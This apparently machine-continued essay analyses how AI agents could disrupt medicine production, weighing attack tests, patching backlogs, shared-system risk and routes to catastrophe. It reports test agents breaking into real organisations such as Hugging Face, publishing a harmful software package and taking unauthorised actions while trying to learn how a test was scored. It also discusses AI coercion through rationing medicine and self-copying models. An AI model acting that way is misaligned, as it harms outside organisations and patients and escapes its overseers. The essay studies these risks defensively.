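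AI could fill some of those gaps. It can correct a programming error quickly and explain how an unfamiliar machine works. The security company Frenos tested whether 10 models could plan attacks on water and power systems using information it supplied. The best three produced a workable plan in about 90 per cent of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. NTV's *Yapay zekanın karanlık yüzü* (2026) reports that three others that Frenos counted among the most advanced succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. Some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have.

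Attackers already use these tools. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help break into several Mexican government organisations, including a water utility. Claude identified a system connected to the utility's industrial equipment as a promising target. The security company Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the control systems, and the AI used known methods rather than new ones, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*. US agencies have since warned that attackers are using AI-assisted malware against a common series of Siemens controllers, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*.

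These results are stronger evidence that AI agents could stop medicine production than that they could secretly sabotage it. An attacker can stop a plant by disabling its Windows computers, as happened at Merck, and AI agents have taken over simulated Windows networks many times. No published test has required an agent to spoil a batch without the laboratory detecting it.

### Agents that attacked real organisations

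In all these tests, the agents attacked targets that the testers had chosen. But between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity task broke into a company that OpenAI hadn't chosen as a target, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

METR, a research non-profit that investigated the attack, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Jungco reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* that an agent also got into four other public services during the test.

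Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. For about a week, OpenAI didn't know what they had done. It moved to contain the agents and later paused part of its training for two weeks.

Ten days after OpenAI's discovery, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, the earliest in April. One of the models, Mythos 5, had published a harmful software package in a public code library, and the package ran on 15 systems, according to the news agency Anadolu. Anthropic then suspended cybersecurity tests by outside parties and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

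The third incident happened at AISI itself, from 25 to 28 July. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. According to AISI's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in a blog post (Willison (2026)), the attempts were unsuccessful and AISI knows of no harm. AISI ended the tests and sealed off the systems it had used for them.

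AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, switched off some safeguards and never explicitly told them what they mustn't do online, according to the legal news site Out-Law. A company that uses agents for ordinary work should see such behaviour less often. Even a rare action becomes likely over many runs, however. At AISI's rate of 10 in 122, the chance of at least one such incident in 50 runs would be

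1 − (112/122)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.99.

More capable models won't necessarily behave better. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Such attacks reach victims through software they get from someone else, as NotPetya reached Merck. With OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, GPT-6 Astra carried out these attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web.

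In POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover*, Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, calls the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents near-misses for operators of critical infrastructure. His company sells security services to such operators, but his description is fair. The agents attacked outsiders as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, so a medicine maker could become a victim without being targeted, as Merck did in 2017.

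### Finding bugs and installing the repairs

AI can also find bugs before attackers do. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest between AI systems that repair software without human help. Together, the systems found 54 of the 70 bugs that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. A repair took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 bugs that nobody had planted and produced repairs for 11 of them.

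Results on real software have been less consistent. In another set of Booz Allen tests, nine leading models did very well on a planted flaw, but all scored zero on a real one in a large software library, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. However, GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during a test, and OpenAI is reporting them to the software's maintainers (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). AI can therefore find new flaws in real programs, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a program has none.

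A software fix protects a plant only once someone installs it. Before that, the equipment supplier has to check that it works with the machine, and then the plant has to test it, document the change and wait for a planned stop. If the plant's tests take two weeks and it stops for maintenance every 12 weeks, the wait for the next stop adds six weeks on average. The known flaw then stays open for about eight weeks, although the NCSC advises dealing with flaws within hours.

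Better bug-finding could make the backlog worse. If a plant receives 10 repairs in those 12 weeks and one engineer spends two working days testing each, testing takes 20 of about 60 working days. If AI finds five times as many bugs, testing at the same rate would take 100 days. The plant could test several repairs together, but if the combined update caused a fault, the engineer would have to find out which repair was responsible.

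Some equipment will never get a repair. Simonovich expects suppliers to protect their current products and stop supporting many older ones. In an April survey by Booz Allen (2026), 56 per cent of respondents named old industrial systems that can't support modern security controls as one of their two biggest obstacles to stricter access checks.

Installing security updates quickly also increases the risk of another failure like CrowdStrike's, especially if AI writes more updates and suppliers release them faster. Plants would do better to follow the NCSC's advice only on office computers and remote-access systems, where intruders usually enter.

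Until a fix is ready, a plant can disconnect the vulnerable system from the internet, restrict who can access it, and keep a tested copy of its programs and settings so that staff can restore them. These measures also help against attacks that don't depend on a bug, such as the intrusion at Stryker and, for the most part, the attacks by the models in Booz Allen's laboratory.

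## What an AI in control of software could do to medicine supply

An AI system could gain control of a company's software by breaking in, or the company could put it in charge to save work. The argument that such control could endanger medicine supply on a large scale has four premises:

1. Essential medicines need working software.
2. A few shared systems reach much of that software.
3. A capable AI could control those systems.
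4. The interruption could last longer than stocks and manual fallback.

If all four are true, such an AI could cause mass harm, or use the threat of it to make governments and companies obey. Whether it would do so depends on its goals and on the people who direct it.

### How well the premises hold

Without software, staff could run an older tablet plant by hand for a while, but not a plant that makes insulin or antibodies. An attacker who cut off only insulin would endanger most of the roughly nine million people worldwide with type 1 diabetes within days of their running out.

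Shared systems reach many companies, but rarely the same essential part of each one. The CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world, yet most drug plants probably kept running or recovered within days. The erase command at Stryker reached tens of thousands of devices, all belonging to one company. Three companies make most of the world's insulin, so an attacker who wanted to stop production would need a weakness that all three share, or three separate break-ins. Suppose that the attacker has an even chance of stopping each company. If the attempts were independent, the chance of stopping all three would be

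0.5³ = 0.125,

or one in eight. But the same AI would use the same skills each time, so success at one company would make success at the others more likely. The chance would then lie between one in eight and one in two. A common supplier, such as a maker of stoppers, could offer a shorter route.

The evidence on AI control has changed quickly. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said that AI agents couldn't yet work on their own for long, because they lost track of their progress and often failed to adapt to obstacles. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a simulated office network in all 12 attempts. It would be far harder to keep control of several drug makers for months while their staff tried to regain it, and no published test has required an AI to do it.

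To hold out that long, an AI would also need computers that its opponents couldn't switch off. Bengio and colleagues reported that models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud servers. In one laboratory study, however, researchers presented code to a model as its own, and the model copied it to new servers when it had the chance. Those experiments used older models, so they are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

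The argument is weakest on how long the interruption would last. West's sites were all running again after 16 days, and Stryker's ordering and distribution after 29. If drug companies hold an average of 75 days' safety stock, as Mordor Intelligence estimated, the stock of a typical product could outlast either stoppage. The effects lasted longer than 75 days at Merck and at Baxter's flooded plant, but Merck kept shipping products, and the hospitals surveyed about the fluid shortage never ran out of fluids. Someone would probably have to keep an outage going on purpose to interrupt the supply of an average product.

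### Accidents and adversaries

CrowdStrike wanted its customers' computers running again as much as they did, so it withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes and told them how to repair the machines. An attacker would want the computers to stay down and would have no reason to give such help, so the recovery would be very different.

| | Accident, such as the CrowdStrike update | Deliberate attack on supply |
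|---|---|---|
| Timing | Chance | When stocks are low or a rival's plant is already closed |
| Companies affected | Those that happen to share the faulty part | Those whose loss leaves no alternative supplier |
| Backups | Usually intact | A likely target |
| Instructions for repair | The vendor publishes them | Defenders have to work them out |
| After the repair | The same fault rarely returns | The attacker may come back another way |

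During the Baxter shortage, other producers still made about 40 per cent of American IV fluids, so a 60-day stock would have lasted 100 days. If an attacker had stopped those producers at the same time, the stock would have lasted only 60 days, and hospitals could have bought more only from foreign suppliers.

An attacker who keeps coming back can also use up a stock that would easily outlast a single attack. Suppose that the first attack stops production for 30 days, and that companies have 75 days' stock and can't rebuild it between attacks. If the defenders learn fast enough to make each stoppage half as long as the last, the total is at most

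30 + 15 + 7.5 + … = 30 / (1 − 0.5) = 60 days,

so the stock never runs out, however often the attacker returns. If each stoppage is four-fifths as long as the last, the total approaches 150 days and the stock runs out during the fourth. The dividing line is three-fifths. Recovery speed after the first attack therefore matters less than how much faster the second recovery is.

People also respond differently once they know they are under attack. After the refrigeration attacks in France, owners took three-quarters of the exposed Danfoss panels there offline in about a week. A government that suspected an attack on insulin supply could allow emergency imports, send engineers from unaffected companies and order plants to disconnect from the internet. These measures would slow production but make it harder for the attacker to return.

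An AI attacker might be more persistent than a human one because it could work on many companies at once, day and night. About 1,200 agents took part in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But defenders could use AI too, and unlike an outside attacker, they can walk into the plant and unplug a cable.

### Stopping, corrupting or rationing

Stopping supply takes the least knowledge, but staff notice immediately, start repairs and warn customers, who can begin to save what they have.

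Corrupting a medicine without being noticed is much harder, and there is little evidence that AI can do it. But a failed attempt, or a false claim to have done it, could still interrupt supply. Suppose an intruder tells a manufacturer that it has altered the mixing temperature in some of the last 50 batches, without saying which. The company may have to hold all 50 until it has checked them, even if the intruder changed nothing. A separate temperature recorder would let the company quickly disprove a false claim.

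Third, an AI could let medicines flow only if people met its conditions. Ransomware gangs already make money in a similar way, but victims have less reason to give in if payment doesn't end the threat. After the attack on Change Healthcare, its owner, UnitedHealth, paid a ransom of about $22 million, and a second group then demanded more money over the same stolen data. An AI that wanted lasting obedience would have to convince people both that it could cut supply and that it would restore supply if they complied.

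Stocks weaken this kind of threat even if nobody uses them. A government with six months' supply of insulin has time to rebuild systems, find another producer or refuse and see whether the threat is real, while one with a week's supply has to decide almost at once. A threat against cholesterol tablets would have little force however large the stock, because patients can safely go weeks without them.

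An AI could also acquire this power without making a threat. If a company has relied on it to run production for ten years, the people who could do the work by hand may have left, and switching the AI off would stop the plant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that an off switch works best when people can stop a system without creating a greater hazard. It recommends planning which functions must continue through independent alternatives. For a medicine plant, this would mean regular practice at running without the AI while experienced staff are still there.

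### An AI that advises and an AI that administers

Bengio and colleagues describe three features of an AI's surroundings that affect how much harm a loss of control could do. Criticality is the importance of the systems it works with. Access covers the channels through which it can affect the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions are the actions it has authority to take. The table applies these features to two uses of AI at the same insulin plant.

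| | Adviser to the operators | Administrator of the plant's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | High, because patients need the insulin | The same |
| Access | Reads the records and sensor data that staff give it | Connects to every computer the company manages |
| Permissions | Writes recommendations | Changes settings, creates accounts and erases devices |
| Effect of one serious error | A bad decision, if an operator accepts the advice | Possibly a stopped plant before anyone has looked |

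The medicine is equally important in both cases, so the difference in danger comes from access and permissions, which a company can change much more easily than patients' need for insulin.

An AI that only gives advice can still do harm. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give the example of an AI assistant in the control room of an electricity grid. An attacker tampers with a document the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. The operator accepts the recommendation because he is tired, short of time and used to good advice. In a medicine company, a false notice about a contaminated ingredient could lead an assistant to recommend discarding good stock. If ten companies used the same assistant and source, they might all discard good stock on the same morning.

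For such systems, Thapa and colleagues propose "bounded deployment", in which the AI has narrow permissions, works behind isolation boundaries and needs human approval for some actions, and staff can reverse what it does. In a medicine plant, an engineer can restore the old setpoint in seconds, but the cells in the tank may already be dead. A person should therefore approve any action that could ruin a batch before the AI takes it, even if the AI can do routine work, such as sorting error messages, without approval.

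An AI administrator could make failures less frequent but make the worst failure larger. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, raises this possibility for AI that underpins connected systems. Suppose ten companies employ human administrators, and each company has one serious failure every ten years. Together they average one failure a year, nearly always at different times. If they all switch to the same AI, which makes one serious mistake every 50 years but makes it everywhere at once, the average falls to 10 / 50 = 0.2 company failures a year. Each company fails one-fifth as often, but patients now face the risk of all ten plants stopping on the same day.

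### From infrastructure attacks to catastrophe

Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that attacks on infrastructure could end in catastrophe. They expect states to build AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks without human help. These agents would probably target electricity, fuel and water, because threatening civilian life gives a state leverage over its enemies. A small country might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its leadership.

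If its makers lost control of such an agent, it could spread copies of itself across networks in many countries. Defenders who cleaned one network would still leave copies on the others, and might never be sure they had found them all. On this account, the danger could come well before any AI is smarter than people.

Dubber and Lazar argue that AI agents could be reliable enough to do this, because network traffic follows precise formats and leaves an agent less to interpret than a robot faces on a battlefield. They add that NotPetya and WannaCry did enormous damage with no ability to adapt. They also argue that large models could be copied without attracting attention, since companies have failed to notice thefts of hundreds of gigabytes. They doubt that a treaty would help, because states can hide such software and outsiders can copy it once it leaks.

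Dubber and Lazar's account leaves some doubt about how long the harm would last. They accept that spreading a large model over scattered computers would slow it down, and that a secret method of attack loses its value once its owner reveals it. This secrecy makes a ban hard to verify, but attackers also lose some of their advantage with each use, because it gives defenders something to fix. A drug maker has to rebuild its own systems from clean backups, keep them isolated and get ingredients delivered, but it doesn't have to remove every copy of the model from the internet. Dubber and Lazar recommend similar measures, including divided networks, manual controls and records that don't depend on computers.

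Their definition of "catastrophe" is also broader than the word may suggest. It covers enormous losses, with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, at the lower end of the scale. If one in 40 people with type 1 diabetes died in a long insulin shortage, the toll would be similar. That would be a terrible loss, but nearly everyone else would be alive and most industry would still work.

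Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that smaller disruptions caused by AI could gradually weaken economies, institutions and public trust until a modest shock sets off failures that reinforce one another and lead to irreversible collapse. She contrasts this "accumulative" route with a "decisive" one, in which a very powerful AI causes a sudden disaster.

Medicine supply has a few small examples of this wear. A plant that draws on its stock of stoppers during a disruption can need months to rebuild it. When Merck borrowed Gardasil doses from the CDC's reserve, the CDC had fewer doses available until Merck returned them. If disruptions come faster than companies can replace the stock they use, the companies will be less prepared for each new one.

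Bales reaches a similar conclusion from a wider set of harms, including cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids, false information and concentrated wealth. Each might be bearable alone, but together they could do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. During a shortage, for example, a false rumour about a medicine could start panic buying and empty shelves that rationing might have kept stocked. Bales chooses to focus on scenarios in which AI's harms outweigh its benefits, and claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study.

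The evidence for steady accumulation is mixed. Past disruptions led CrowdStrike to release its data files in stages and Google's London engineers to practise starting their generators by hand, which made later disruptions less likely or less harmful. The accumulative view would be persuasive for medicine supply if stocks and skills were shrinking faster than such lessons spread, but nobody has compared the two rates. Kasirzadeh also has to explain why the final collapse would be irreversible, a much stronger claim than that supply would become fragile.

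Sienicki and Sienicki concentrate on that last step, and distinguish three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future. Widespread infrastructure failure isn't enough to show that any of them will happen. Someone who predicts a permanent outcome has to explain why the damage would spread, why attempts to contain it would fail, and why people couldn't rebuild. A society that hasn't recovered by a certain date may still recover later.

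They separate the chance of a disaster from the chance that it has a permanent result. With invented figures, suppose that the chance of a civilisation-wide disaster caused by AI is 10 per cent, and that people would avoid all three permanent outcomes in 99 out of 100 such disasters. The chance of a permanent outcome by this route is then

0.10 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates of their own, because nobody knows the real values. They also count permanent outcomes that involve no disaster. An AI that controlled medicine supply and rationed it in exchange for obedience might belong there. Every patient could receive every dose while people lost their say over how they live.

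### An AI's own need for supplies

The research organisation AI Impacts has argued that an AI that killed everyone would probably destroy itself too, because it needs electricity, and people run the power plants and replace the broken parts. Its specialised chips last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes a chain of companies around the world, and some of the knowledge needed exists only in the heads of experienced engineers.

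Dependence on human workers should restrain an AI that aims to keep running for a long time. Chip engineers and electricians need insulin, antibiotics and blood like everyone else, so a general collapse of medicine supply would also harm the people who keep the AI running. Dubber and Lazar stress that software agents need no fuel or ammunition, but an agent that cuts off a region's electricity may also disable the computers it runs on there.

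AI Impacts considers several ways an AI might get around this problem. It might learn the skills it lacks, but it would have to test them before risking its existence, and people could hardly miss it building its own chip factories. It might persuade or force skilled workers to help, but it would need the cooperation of a great many people in different countries. One reader objected that AI Impacts makes too little effort to see the problem from the AI's side, and so misses ways to reduce these difficulties.

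Automation could weaken this dependence over time. If robots maintained power stations and chip plants, an AI would depend on fewer people staying healthy. But the change would probably be gradual. An AI that can do 90 per cent of the maintenance still needs people for the other 10 per cent, and a power station may stop if that work isn't done, even if the rest is automated.

Until then, the dependence gives an AI more reason to coerce people than to kill them. It could keep medicine flowing to workers it needs and threaten others. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI that had already taken control could order people to do its work and would have no need to hurry. So a long period of uninterrupted medicine deliveries wouldn't prove that people were in charge of them.

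The restraint works only if the AI plans far ahead, as AI Impacts acknowledges. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to learn how a test was scored, and nothing in the published findings suggests that they considered the effects on their own future. An AI with a narrow task could likewise damage a supplier, and it would have no reason to spare the power supply for the sake of chips it might need in five years.

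People could also exploit an AI's dependence on electricity. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) mentions that humanity might shut down electricity worldwide to stop an AI it couldn't control. That would be a desperate choice, because it would also stop the medicine plants. Cutting power to particular data centres would do far less harm, if people could find the right ones.

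### Regional shortage, national emergency or permanent collapse

These outcomes need very different assumptions, and evidence for one is often little help with the next.

| Outcome | What would have to happen | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regional shortage | A major supplier stops for longer than local stocks last | The US shortage of IV fluids in 2024 |
| National emergency | Several suppliers or the power grid fail together, and reserves and imports can't fill the gap | Government and insurance scenarios |
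| Permanent global collapse | Industry stops almost everywhere, repairs fail for years and survivors never rebuild | No precedent in the industrial age |

A regional shortage is quite plausible. One successful attack would be enough if it hit the right company, such as the only maker of a medicine with little stock. Attackers have already stopped production at companies as large as Merck and Stryker, and a few weeks of stock can determine whether a stoppage causes a delay or a shortage.

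To cause a national emergency, the attacker would have to overcome rival suppliers, public reserves and foreign help at the same time. A long power failure could do this more easily than separate attacks on drug companies, because it would stop factories, refrigerators, pharmacies and payments together. The UK Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack*, a scenario from the national risk register, warns that a failure of Britain's electricity transmission system could severely disrupt all other critical systems. Britain has never had a nationwide loss of power, and the scenario rates the likelihood of one as low.

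The length of such a failure would depend on what the attackers damaged. A power company can reinstall software in days or weeks. Denkenberger and colleagues note that large transformers are often custom-built and can take months or years to replace. An attack that destroyed many of them would be much more dangerous for patients than one that only shut down the control computers.

Published estimates of the cost are large but don't describe the end of industrial society. In a 2015 scenario from Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, an attack on the US grid costs $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version (Canadian Underwriter, *Cyber attack on U.S. power grid reveals potentially catastrophic impact*, 2015). Allianz Commercial (2026) cites a later Lloyd's estimate of $3.5 trillion over five years for a major global cyberattack. That is less than 1 per cent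 of world output over the same period.

These figures are rough. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* warns that estimates can vary tenfold depending on assumptions about recovery. There are also few past events to check them against. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, could assemble only 24 major cyber events since 1998 and had to rely on public estimates of what they cost. Financial estimates are also a poor measure of harm to patients, because a missing vial of a cheap antibiotic hardly affects the total.

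Permanent collapse would require industry to fail on nearly every continent and not recover. Denkenberger and colleagues think a coordinated cyberattack on many power grids could conceivably disrupt industry worldwide. The world has only a few months of stored food, so they expect the food to run out before industry returns unless people prepare better. But they think the loss of industry is unlikely to directly cause human extinction.

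Their optimism about food rests on crop yields from before industrial farming, about 1.3 tonnes of dry food per hectare a year. On the world's roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland, that would give

1.5 billion × 1.3 ≈ 2 billion tonnes.

Eight billion people who each eat half a kilogram of dry food a day need about 1.5 billion tonnes a year, which leaves a quarter of the harvest for seed, spoilage and working animals. The harvest would be enough in theory, but people would also have to move food without fuel, using carts and converted sailing ships. The researchers proposed a shortwave radio network to spread instructions and keep people from panicking. Many of their ideas were still untested, and they estimated that only thousands of people knew about them.

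Civilisation might still fail to recover. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that survivors might lack easily accessible fossil fuels, face a less stable climate or lose essential technical knowledge. These are reasons to worry, but they don't show how likely such a failure is. Several members of the team work for ALLFED, which promotes preparation for such disasters, so they have an interest in the subject receiving attention. Their judgement that direct extinction is unlikely is somewhat more credible because it runs against that interest.

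Research on extinction supports the same judgement. According to The Sociable, the American research institute RAND studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate manipulation, and concluded that none would plausibly cause human extinction unless someone intended it. RAND's Michael Vermeer explained in Scientific American that even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The study did not cover a loss of medicine or electricity, but the death of everyone with type 1 diabetes would reduce the world's population by about 0.1 per cent.

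Estimates of how many people could eat after a collapse don't account for those who also need medicines. Some small-scale production of medicines would be possible. During the Second World War, Eva and Viktor Saxl made insulin from water buffalo pancreases in a borrowed laboratory in Shanghai and supplied about 200 people. Keeping nine million people alive this way would take 45,000 such laboratories.
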